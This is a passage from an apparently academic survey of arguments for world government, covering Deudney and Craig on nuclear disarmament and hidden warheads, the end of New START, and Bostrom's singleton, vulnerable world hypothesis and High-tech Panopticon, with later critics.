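Some parts of the plan have precedents. The Antarctic Treaty has kept a continent free of weapons since 1961, and its members may inspect one another's stations. Deudney credits one-worldist ideas with guiding the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and found an unexpected partner in Ronald Reagan. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. But a country giving up its last warheads would have to trust others with its survival. Washington and Moscow did not have to do that when they made their cuts, because each kept more than enough weapons to destroy the other.

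In a review of *Bounding Power*, Inoguchi (2008) complained that Deudney had not explained how the world would reach his union without the violence and hierarchy he wanted to avoid. Deudney later answered that countries without nuclear weapons could start by adopting the education, oaths and ceremonies among themselves, then invite the nuclear powers to join and put pressure on them. This gives the project a way to start, but only among countries that have no warheads to dismantle.

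### Craig's reply

Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* takes Deudney's goal literally. If even the strongest states are to depend on the union for their security, they must stop depending on their own nuclear weapons. Craig argues that they would refuse, as in 1946, for fear that somebody else had hidden a few warheads. In his essay on non-nuclear peace, he asks committed disarmers whether they would really want President Bernie Sanders to scrap the last American bomb if the only other nuclear power were a Russia whose neo-Stalinist ruler had designs on Europe.

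A union could give Sanders the certainty he needs only if it had the power to find and seize hidden weapons. That would require the right to enter any building in any country and enough force to overcome an army that resisted. Craig concludes that such a union would be the kind of hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid.

Craig also asks who would run the union. Deudney wants a liberal order, and in 2012 he and the political scientist John Ikenberry proposed that the United States use its power to spread liberal democracy. Craig thinks only the United States would have the resources to build such a union and act against violators. He thinks Russia and China would see this as American rule under another name and refuse to join, as Stalin did in 1946. He is also sure that the United States would not disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the union.

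Without Russia and China, the union would have nuclear-armed rivals outside it. It would need an army, a foreign policy and a central command over its own nuclear weapons. If Russia invaded the Baltic states, the union would have to accept the invasion or go to war. Craig says this is roughly the world we already have.

His point about hidden weapons is the strongest part of this reply. The point about American leadership depends heavily on the 2012 proposal and fits Deudney's other work less well. In the 2016 interview, Deudney said the United States had once led efforts to reform the world order but had become the major obstacle to them. Under his 2024 plan, members would monitor one another, with Russian inspectors visiting American sites and American inspectors visiting Russian ones. Stalin's objection to an American-run agency would apply much less to that arrangement. But the plan leaves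 open what would happen if inspectors found something and the host sent them home.

Craig also moves quickly from the powers a global body would need to the conclusion that it must stand in a hierarchy above its members. An inspectorate with a right of entry and a small police force would give orders on only one subject, and its members could still bar it from all others. Whether such a body would be enough would depend on how a suspected member behaved.

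### Waiting, primacy or compromise

If the union must be liberal and include every nuclear power, Craig sees only two ways to create it. One is to wait for Russia and China to become liberal. Deudney and Ikenberry came close to recommending this when they wrote that the West should rely more on its attraction than on pressure. Craig replies that nobody can be sure these countries will ever liberalise, and that other illiberal states may acquire nuclear weapons in the meantime. Recommending an indefinite wait is also inconsistent with believing that nuclear anarchy is an emergency.

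The other way is nuclear primacy, in which the United States would seek weapons accurate enough to destroy most of an enemy's missiles on the ground and defences able to stop the rest. If it succeeded, it could tell Russia and China to join the liberal order or risk defeat. Craig thinks this is the most logical strategy for someone whose real goal is American leadership. Primacy could even end the danger of general nuclear war, since only one country would still have nuclear weapons. But the attempt might cause such a war, and success would create an American world state, the opposite of what Deudney wants.

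Changes in technology could make primacy more tempting. Submarines have been the best hiding place for missiles because radio waves and light barely penetrate the sea. In 2016 Deudney saw growing signs that computers and cheap underwater drones were ending this protection. If he was right, leaving deterrence alone is also risky, because it could become less stable without anyone deciding to change it.

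Craig rejects both options and proposes a compromise among the great powers. They would create a state that held every weapon of war and drop the demand that it be liberal or American-led. It would have to guarantee each of them, including the United States, that no member kept nuclear weapons or could rebuild them. Because a general nuclear war might leave only a few survivors, they would have to agree before one happened. Craig sees an opportunity in America's lead over its rivals, which many scholars called the unipolar moment. He takes Deudney's fear of tyranny seriously but treats it as a problem in designing the state.

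Craig doesn't say how to solve that problem, and his proposal makes it harder. A liberal world state could at least promise elections, free speech and independent courts. If Russia and China had to accept the constitution too, those guarantees would be among the first things they bargained over. His criticism of waiting also applies to his own plan, which requires the leaders of every nuclear power to recognise the danger at about the same time and accept terms that none has yet offered.

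### Ten hidden warheads

Suppose every nuclear-armed country has joined one of these orders and declared that it has no warheads left. A defector then reports that a large member kept ten. Craig describes the powers his world state must have but not its institutions, so its column in the table shows what those powers would require.

| | Deudney's union | Craig's world state |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | The other members, using the common inventory | Its own inspectors, who may enter any site |
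| Who decides? | Courts with authority over breaches of the union's rules | Its own government and courts |
| Who enforces? | Police and courts, against individuals; no general enforcer | Its own forces, which hold all the weapons of war |
| May the suspect leave? | Yes | No |

Under either a world state or a looser union, plutonium records would be too imprecise for inspectors to prove that enough for ten warheads was not missing. A warhead needs roughly four to eight kilograms of plutonium, so ten would need at most about 80. The United States has reported a gap of about 2.4 tonnes between the plutonium it should have according to its records and the amount it has measured. Decades of waste and poor measurement can explain a gap of that size, so there is no reason to think anyone stole the plutonium.

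The inspectors would therefore have to search buildings and question people. The world state is better placed to do this, because it could send inspectors unannounced and protect informants from their own government. In Deudney's union, the suspected state's own police would control access to the buildings and the witnesses. The world state's chances of finding a hidden stockpile would also improve over time. The tritium that boosts most modern warheads decays by about half every twelve years, so maintaining the stockpile would require a secret organisation, and each new employee might talk.

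Somebody then has to decide whether the defector is telling the truth. Suppose one member in twenty cheats, and intelligence services catch 90 per cent of the cheats but also accuse 10 per cent of the honest members. About two-thirds of the accused would be innocent. Courts that demanded proof would let many cheats escape, while a government that acted on suspicion would attack innocent countries, as the United States did in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Deudney's courts are more likely to let cheats escape, and Craig's state, with its army ready, is more likely to attack the innocent.

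If the warheads are real, a court in Deudney's union could charge the country's leaders, but that country's own police would have to arrest them. The country could also announce that it was leaving the union, much as North Korea left the treaty that banned it from having nuclear weapons. In 1993 international inspectors asked to examine two sites where they suspected North Korea was hiding evidence of plutonium production. North Korea refused and threatened to withdraw. It withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

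The recessed arsenals give Deudney a partial answer. If eight other countries each had five fortified sites, ten warheads could not destroy all forty, and the victims could eventually rebuild their weapons and retaliate. The cheat's monopoly would last for weeks or months, which makes hiding ten warheads much less attractive than in a fully disarmed world. Until then, however, the cheat could threaten ten cities. The defector's story alone might also start a race to rebuild, since every government would know the danger of being last. Thomas Schelling warned in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, countries would have plans for rebuilding them at very short notice, and that every crisis would be a nuclear crisis. Craig grants that recessed arsenals are at least a serious attempt to deal with cheating, but he doesn't think they solve the problem.

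The world state could send its army, but the rebel government would have ten nuclear weapons and might destroy several cities in response. If the world state held back, it would no longer have the monopoly on which Craig's whole argument relies. Craig allows that a world government might keep some nuclear weapons for a time, and it could use these to deter the rebels. The world would then depend on nuclear deterrence again, between a government and one of its own provinces. A world state has a real advantage in preventing new weapons over the years, but little against a member that already has them.

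Hidden warheads would be an even bigger problem before the world state existed. The state could not search a country that had not yet accepted its authority, and no nuclear power would hand over its weapons until somebody had searched the others. Craig's argument about the last two or three nuclear powers thus applies to his own proposal. A gradual handover could reduce the risk at each stage, but the great powers would need to monitor one another throughout, much as Deudney suggests.

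### Attachment to the weapons

Lewis-Jones, a doctoral researcher at Cardiff University, thinks the dispute between Deudney and Craig leaves out the prior question of why nuclear-armed countries have not already agreed to some such plan, if their weapons threaten their own survival. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", yet both their countries still have thousands of warheads. To show that the danger remains, Lewis-Jones cites a war game about a conflict over Taiwan in which three of the 15 rounds ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange.

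He bases his answer on ontological security, a stable sense of who one is. Scholars who apply the idea to states argue that governments sometimes value this more than physical safety. An arsenal and a familiar enemy can both become part of a country's identity. NATO, for example, calls itself a nuclear alliance and says it will remain one as long as nuclear weapons exist. The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen has argued that even a dangerous rivalry can be reassuring because it gives each side a settled role.

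This would obstruct both designs. Deudney's union would require the nuclear powers to dismantle the weapons that mark their status and to treat their rivals as partners. Craig's world state would require them to make the same sacrifices and also give up their armies and sovereignty.

Identity plausibly explains part of this behaviour, but ordinary fear can also explain much of it. Craig lists Libya, Iraq and Ukraine as countries that gave up nuclear weapons or projects and later suffered attacks by nuclear powers. A government that has noticed this has a reason to keep its bombs whatever its identity. Cases where the danger changed but the identity did not would help separate the two explanations. Britain and France kept their weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, which fits Lewis-Jones's account, though they may also have wanted insurance against a hostile Russia. South Africa dismantled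 its six bombs around 1990, when apartheid was ending and Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, so its identity and its fears changed together.

Lewis-Jones recommends common security, an idea promoted in 1982 by an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Countries would seek safety with their rivals rather than against them. The great powers would keep their sovereignty and status, which should make disarmament less humiliating. He also thinks liberal countries could stop contradicting themselves by professing human rights while preparing to kill millions of civilians.

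This might make it easier to begin either plan, but it would not reveal the ten warheads. A government that was proud of having disarmed could still suspect its neighbour of cheating, and Lewis-Jones does not say who would investigate.

### After the treaties

The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. In 2019 it left the treaty banning medium-range land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped when the pandemic began in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. New START never limited warheads in storage, so it could not have dealt with ten hidden warheads.

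Deudney, writing before the treaty expired, blamed governments for failing to keep up arms control, rather than arms control itself. The treaty on medium-range missiles partly supports him, since it led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles under inspection. But his plan consists of successively deeper steps, and governments have gone back on the shallow ones. The United States left those two treaties by using exit clauses written into them, and Deudney would give the members of his union the same right to leave. He could make the union more durable by removing that right, but the union would then be closer to a world state.

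Craig can cite the same events as evidence that agreements between sovereign states do not last, but they count even more strongly against his own remedy. The United States and Russia could not replace a treaty that allowed each of them 1,550 deployed warheads, and his compromise would require them to give up all their weapons of war. It would also have to include China, which has been enlarging its arsenal quickly.

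Some one-worldists have hoped that a limited nuclear attack would shock governments into cooperating. Deudney used to share this hope, but by 2016 he thought an attack might just as easily lead to more arms racing and further attacks. Craig told E-International Relations that he could not see how popular politics would end anarchy either, and that he would be delighted if someone convinced him he was wrong.

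## 2005 to 2019: Bostrom's singleton and vulnerable world hypothesis

Deudney and Craig designed their institutions for nuclear weapons, which so far only states have built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, asked what political order could cope with dangerous inventions in general, including ones nobody has made yet. He started with the concept of a singleton, which is broad enough to cover almost any answer.

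### The singleton

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton has a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could defy it.

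A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could have both powers. So could a superintelligent machine, if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. The machine might do so little beyond keeping the peace that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom also includes a moral code under which people favour others who follow it. Once enough people follow such a code and can tell who doesn't, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. If the code is detailed enough to direct what people do, the whole world will act towards common goals even though nobody is in charge.

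Bostrom's singleton could rule by fear, whereas Wendt's world state has to be legitimate. But Wendt would let countries keep control of their own economies, so his state might lack a singleton's control over major matters such as taxation. Deudney's union could not prevent threats to its own supremacy, as a singleton can, because any member could leave and rearm. Craig's world state, which holds every weapon of war, comes closest to a singleton.

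All singletons can solve global coordination problems, which is why Bostrom groups such different arrangements together. He lists four problems that many independent powers might never solve:

- arms races, including races for weapons that do not exist yet;
- a rush to colonise space that uses up its resources, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts if there is no singleton;
- extreme inequality, if one state or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or dispossess everyone else;
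- evolution towards a future nobody wants, if competition rewards the wrong traits for long enough.

A singleton that can solve these problems may choose not to. A dictator, for example, could end every arms race but keep the world's wealth for himself. Bostrom accepts this and says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

Bostrom considers a bad singleton the main risk. When an ordinary state adopts a ruinous policy, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, foreign ideas reach it and reformers can point to a country that does better. A bad singleton would lack these checks, and Korab-Karpowicz later defended a world of many states for similar reasons. A good singleton, though, might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Bostrom also mentions the burden of extra bureaucracy and the danger that somebody will try to create a singleton by force.

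A bad singleton could also last forever. Wendt expected a despotic world state to fail because its subjects would keep struggling for recognition, but Bostrom points out that surveillance and mind-control technology might let a singleton stop every internal challenge before it began.

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 Bostrom thought this "more likely true than not", partly because of the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international organisations. This evidence has the same weakness as Wendt's count of political communities, because conquest produced much of the trend. Bostrom also argues that one group might get so far ahead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology that it could stop others from catching up. Or a catastrophe might persuade people to accept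 a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. He adds that some technologies, such as cryptography, work against a singleton by making central control harder. His forecast is easier to satisfy than Wendt's because more arrangements would count.

### The urn and the easy bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives a reason for wanting at least some of a singleton's powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because nobody knows how to uninvent something. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since it has never had a policy for avoiding one.

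A long run of harmless draws is some evidence that black balls are rare. It would be strong evidence if inventions came out at random, but they come in a rough order, and later ones often give people more power over matter and living things than earlier ones. Bostrom says that a realistic urn would be a long tube, with some of the balls tied together.

Bostrom's main illustration begins on 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

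In this imagined history, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and each person he tells may tell others. Even if President Roosevelt believes him and bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the government is hiding, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will make the same discovery independently.

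In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, after the first few cities are destroyed, governments have the public support to seize batteries and ban the making of glass. They pay informers, raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials, but people still leave the cities. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the survivors pass the secret down to descendants who will one day make glass again.

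In 1933, nobody knew that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. They are hard to make because of physics, not because of anything governments did. This makes it hard to argue that good institutions would have coped with easily made bombs, but it is not evidence that an equally easy way to kill millions exists elsewhere, such as in biology.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition, his description of the present world, has three features.

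"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. The first is limited preventive policing. States catch many criminals, but they cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The second is limited global governance, meaning that the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states think their vital security is at stake. The third is diverse motives. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

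Bostrom adds a second problem to the lack of authority above states, which is that states cannot fully control the people within them. Even well-run countries have murders, but a society can survive them because each murderer kills few people. If one murderer could kill a million, the same murder rate would end the society.

By devastation Bostrom means a disaster that kills at least 15 per cent of humanity, cuts world output by more than half for over a decade, or does comparable harm. Fifteen per cent of the 7.7 billion people reported by the United Nations (2019) is nearly 1.2 billion. The two world wars and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed less than half that share of humanity. The Great Depression cut world output by perhaps 15 per cent at most, and the economy had largely recovered a few years later.

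Bostrom set the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, though he also names a stricter version of the hypothesis that requires extinction. He chose the lower threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Somebody who distrusts government surveillance might still accept it if the alternative was the regular destruction of whole regions. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also weakens the case for an irreversible remedy, because survivors could recover from such a disaster but might never escape a bad singleton.

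The vulnerable world hypothesis also changes the second premise of the older argument, that someone will eventually use or release the technology if states remain under anarchy. Einstein and Craig worried that somebody might use a known weapon in any given year, whereas Bostrom worries that any invention might bring a new danger. Nuclear deterrence would not protect against such a danger, even if it worked forever.

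### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways a technology could devastate civilisation. They differ in who does the damage and why, so they call for different remedies.

| Type | Example | Who does the damage | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few people who want to destroy | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states with a reason to attack | Global governance |
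| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, with ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people who miscalculate | More caution, if everybody observes it |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm it does. If anyone could make a hydrogen bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if those five people could spend the year making a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

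Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. In a world of 7.7 billion, one in a million is 7,700 people. If several hundred of them each destroyed one city, they would devastate civilization, even if they did not know one another or share a goal.

In a Type 2a case, ordinary self-interest would lead powerful states to cause the destruction. Bostrom imagines a Cold War without secure retaliation, in which submarines were easy to track, one nuclear explosion could wreck other warheads over a wide area, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. Each government would know that whoever struck first would survive, and that its enemy knew this too, so fear alone could start the war. The real Cold War may have come closer to this than people realised. Bostrom quotes a former commander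 of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

Bostrom's remedy is a global institution that orders every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspects as intrusively as necessary, or keeps its own arsenal in case a country cheats. He calls the solution "trivial" given effective global governance, which is true only because he counts governance as effective when it can enforce such an order. Inspectors would still have to find, say, ten hidden warheads, and the institution would still have to decide what to do about the member that had them.

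Type 2b involves many people who each do a little harm because they benefit from it. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, with the world facing 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of 3. No single driver or factory would matter. Officials could fine polluters afterwards and let a few escape, so this danger would not justify cameras in people's homes. But preventing it would require nearly every large country to take part, and each would be tempted to leave the effort to the others. Bostrom thinks a global institution could compel them to take part.

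Type 0 is an accident. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Nine years earlier, scientists had correctly calculated that the first atomic test would not set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the earlier one.

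Bostrom excludes from Type 0 cases where rivalry pushes people into a risk they already know about. If the Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and needed ten years to rule it out, American leaders might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom would class that as Type 2a. A clearer example of Type 0 is his physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into "strange matter", though physicists consider the chance of this negligible. In a Type 0 case, even a united world would choose to go ahead, so neither policing nor global governance would directly prevent the catastrophe. More caution might prevent it, as long as no less careful group ran the experiment. A global authority could help by enforcing a delay, but only after somebody had noticed the risk.

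### Why milder remedies are not enough

Bostrom argues for policing and global governance largely by ruling out the alternatives. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, people can stop developing technology, change the motives of those who would misuse it, or strengthen policing, global governance, or both.

Bostrom uses "technology" broadly, to include ideas and methods of organisation as well as machines, so stopping it would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making nuclear weapons easier to build. This approach could gain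 time, but it would not solve the problem if attack remained easier than defence.

Changing motives would help most with Type 2a, where only a few governments matter. A safe first strike would be much less frightening if the nuclear powers regarded one another as Finland and Sweden do. With Type 2b, Bostrom guesses that half of humanity might do something slightly harmful to save less than 1 per cent of their income. Even if people became twice as altruistic, they would resist only slightly larger temptations.

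For Type 1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people would use a new weapon, and that the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Reducing the 10,000 to 5,000 then lowers the chance of devastation from 100 to about 92 per cent. Police who stopped nine attackers in ten would lower it to 75 per cent, and police who stopped 99 in a hundred would lower it to 50 per cent. This is why Bostrom asks for near-perfect policing, which no country has ever had.

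Secrecy fails for the reasons Szilard discovers in the story. It also gets harder as more people share the secret, because any one of them can publish it. If each of 100 physicists independently had a 2 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 per cent. Some would do so with good intentions. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published information about the hydrogen bomb because the article's writer thought official secrecy was dangerous.

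Restricting access to materials works well for plutonium, which is rare and hard to make, but not for glass and batteries. Deterrence would also fail against people who are willing to die, even if the police caught all of them afterwards. It would not help much with a safe first strike either, because Bostrom defines the case so that the victim cannot retaliate.

Bostrom rejects each of these measures only as a general solution. A combination might deal with most of the dangers likely to arise, and he agrees that partial measures are a sensible place to start. His case against them also depends on how he defines the hypothesis. If a cheap vaccine or filter arrived in time to make a new germ harmless, the germ would not make devastation extremely likely, so it would not be a black ball. Defensive technology is thus mainly relevant to whether the hypothesis is true, which Bostrom already assumes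 when he compares remedies. Critics have focused on this point and on surveillance.

Some dangers would require both of the remaining remedies. If one release of a germ could kill billions, a single country without adequate policing would endanger everybody. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates, and says that other countries would have grounds for complaint even if it were otherwise well governed and its citizens had a constitutional right to privacy. Global governance would then mean forcing reluctant countries to watch their own citizens, which would be far more intrusive than sending inspectors to mines and factories, as Baruch proposed.

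### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how intensive preventive policing might become. The name comes from a prison design in which guards can see every inmate. In his scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby.

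If something looks suspicious, the computer passes the recording to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that already have enough sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Other software and people monitor the officers.

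Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of the ways such a system could be used. He also describes milder versions. In one, a random group of 100 citizens would watch an anonymous recording and vote on whether to send it to the authorities. In another, only people on a list of special concern would have to wear tags.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. Covering 7.7 billion people would cost about $1.08 trillion a year. Whether that is below 1 per cent depends on how world output is measured. One method converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. Another, purchasing-power parity, adjusts for a dollar buying more in some countries than in others, which makes poorer economies look larger.

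The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2019 at $88.5 trillion by market exchange rates and $140.6 trillion by purchasing-power parity. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives the same market figure. *The size of the world economy in 2019*, also from the World Bank, puts output by purchasing-power parity somewhat lower, at $133 trillion, which would still keep the cost near 0.8 per cent.

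| Year | Population | Cost at $140 each | Share of output, market rates | Share of output, purchasing-power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 (projected) | 8.2 billion | $1.15 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Bostrom's statement was therefore correct for 2019 only at purchasing-power parity. At market rates, the price would have had to fall to about $115 per person. The market measure is probably better for cameras and computer chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity suits local officers' wages better. By 2026, the same $140 would be less than 1 per cent on either measure, partly because inflation has reduced its value. The second row uses the population projection in the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) and the IMF's projections of output.

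The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent matters little to the argument. The $140 figure is more doubtful, because Bostrom assumes it rather than adding up the cost of each part. At that price, a district of 1,000 people would have $140,000 a year to pay for 1,000 tags, computing, data storage, and officers on duty day and night. He expects falling hardware costs and better artificial intelligence to make this affordable, and he thinks the system might save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. If the system did cost around 1 per cent of output, money would not be the main obstacle.

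### Acting before the danger is visible

Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, but Bostrom doubts that there would be time to respond if governments waited until one came into view. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that they might be annihilated on any day, and countries spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A greater danger might make governments more willing to reach an agreement, but it might also give them stronger reasons to cheat on it or stay out.

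Even willing governments are slow, because they have to understand the problem, negotiate terms and build an institution. By the time the last country is ready to join, an earlier one may have changed its mind. Bostrom mentions one encouraging case, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But industry found substitutes for those chemicals, and a state would find it harder to replace a weapon that could win a war.

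Surveillance might have to start even faster. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory publishes a paper and, the following week, a blogger explains how anybody could use it for mass murder. Governments might have days or hours to respond, while the Panopticon would take years to build. He suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which makes oppression more likely even if nobody intends it, and he suggests technical safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to approve each use. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

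If the danger would come without warning, this is a good argument for preparing early. But people would have to accept the system before they had any evidence that they needed it, whereas they pay for fire brigades because they have seen houses burn. Bostrom expects strong public support for the Panopticon after a few major cities have been destroyed, and he concedes that without such proof people may never be willing to act.

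The order of the two remedies also matters. Bostrom observes that states' ability to watch their citizens is improving much faster than the world is moving towards effective global governance. He thinks that stronger domestic control, without a reliable way to settle disputes between states, could make a Type 2a catastrophe more likely. The bloodiest wars in history depended on governments good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Surveillance alone could therefore reduce the danger from lone attackers while increasing the danger from governments.

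### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers one reason in favour of worldwide surveillance and world government, and says that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Other reasons could outweigh it, and he does not claim that either measure would be desirable all things considered.

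Bostrom says little about the objections because he considers them well known. They include despots who never need to fear rebellion, people who become bland and cautious because everything is on the record, and a world government that adopts a bad ideology and allows no alternatives. He also lists benefits unrelated to black balls, such as less crime and fewer wars, but doesn't weigh them against the objections.

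His argument also supports narrower powers than a singleton has. The police would need to stop only acts that almost everyone condemns, so the hypothesis does not justify pursuing dissidents. A global institution would need to prevent wars between great powers, arms races and the worst shared disasters, but it could leave taxes and most other matters to its members. An institution strong enough to overrule a great power might not keep to those limits, and Tinnevelt's doubts about a minimal world state apply here too. The argument also does not require the institution to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that, under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose order in an emergency would be enough.

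For now, Bostrom suggests starting with biology. Governments could track key materials and equipment, check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories and improve protection for whistleblowers. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. Funders could ask whether a line of research would help terrorists. A country could adopt most of these measures on its own, but someone turned away by its laboratories could still look for a country with laxer rules.

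## 2019 to 2026: whether worldwide surveillance would work and whether it is needed

Bostrom warns that modest measures, such as those he suggests for biology, cover only "special subsets of scenarios" and may not work for long. He therefore thinks general protection would require near-perfect policing and strong global governance. Some critics reply that governments should control research instead of watching everyone. Others doubt that surveillance would work, or think several narrower measures could provide most of the protection.

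### Governing research before it produces a weapon

Bostrom's hypothesis is about what happens "if technological development continues". The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, finds this condition ambiguous, because development could continue with or without careful direction. He argues that Bostrom assumes nobody directs it when he compares invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. Under that assumption, governments have to wait for a dangerous invention to appear and then control its use through surveillance and policing.

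Ćirković would rather have researchers map possible technologies before they are invented, showing which inventions each one depends on, much like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Governments could then steer research away from the dangerous branches. He compares the map to a mechanic's knowledge of a car. A mechanic can't describe all of its thousands of parts, but knows what each group does and which ones tend to fail.

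Bostrom had already covered some of this with differential technological development, which he notes makes sense only if there are signs of how harmful a technology will be before it is invented. But Ćirković has found a gap in Bostrom's description of the present world, which includes weak policing and weak global governance but not weak control over what scientists choose to invent.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that such a map would be only partly right. H. G. Wells described atomic war in a 1914 novel that helped inspire Szilard. Yet Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, and Admiral Leahy, speaking "as an expert in explosives", said the bomb would never go off. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses Leahy's mistake to show that a real danger can seem absurd until somebody understands the science behind it.

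A good map would also help attackers. Nielsen compares the problem to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, once told an interviewer that one way to make a crude bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. A physicist who read the interview worked out a design. Taylor's bomb still needed plutonium, which is hard to get, but a map might reveal weapons that don't need anything rare.

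Controlling research would still require global governance, because a laboratory in an uncooperative country could make a dangerous discovery. But it would involve far fewer people than worldwide surveillance. UNESCO counted the equivalent of about 9 million full-time researchers in 2018, or roughly one person in 900. Governments would have to act before the discovery, because afterwards they would need to worry about anyone who could follow the instructions.

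### One plotter in a million

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI dramatically cuts the cost and labour of mass surveillance, which makes Bostrom's hope of an affordable Panopticon more plausible. Distinguishing the few people who plan mass murder from everybody else is a harder problem.

At Bostrom's figure of one potential city-destroyer per million people, a world of 8 billion would have 8,000. A surveillance system that caught 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. The resulting harm would depend on how much damage each of those eight could do.

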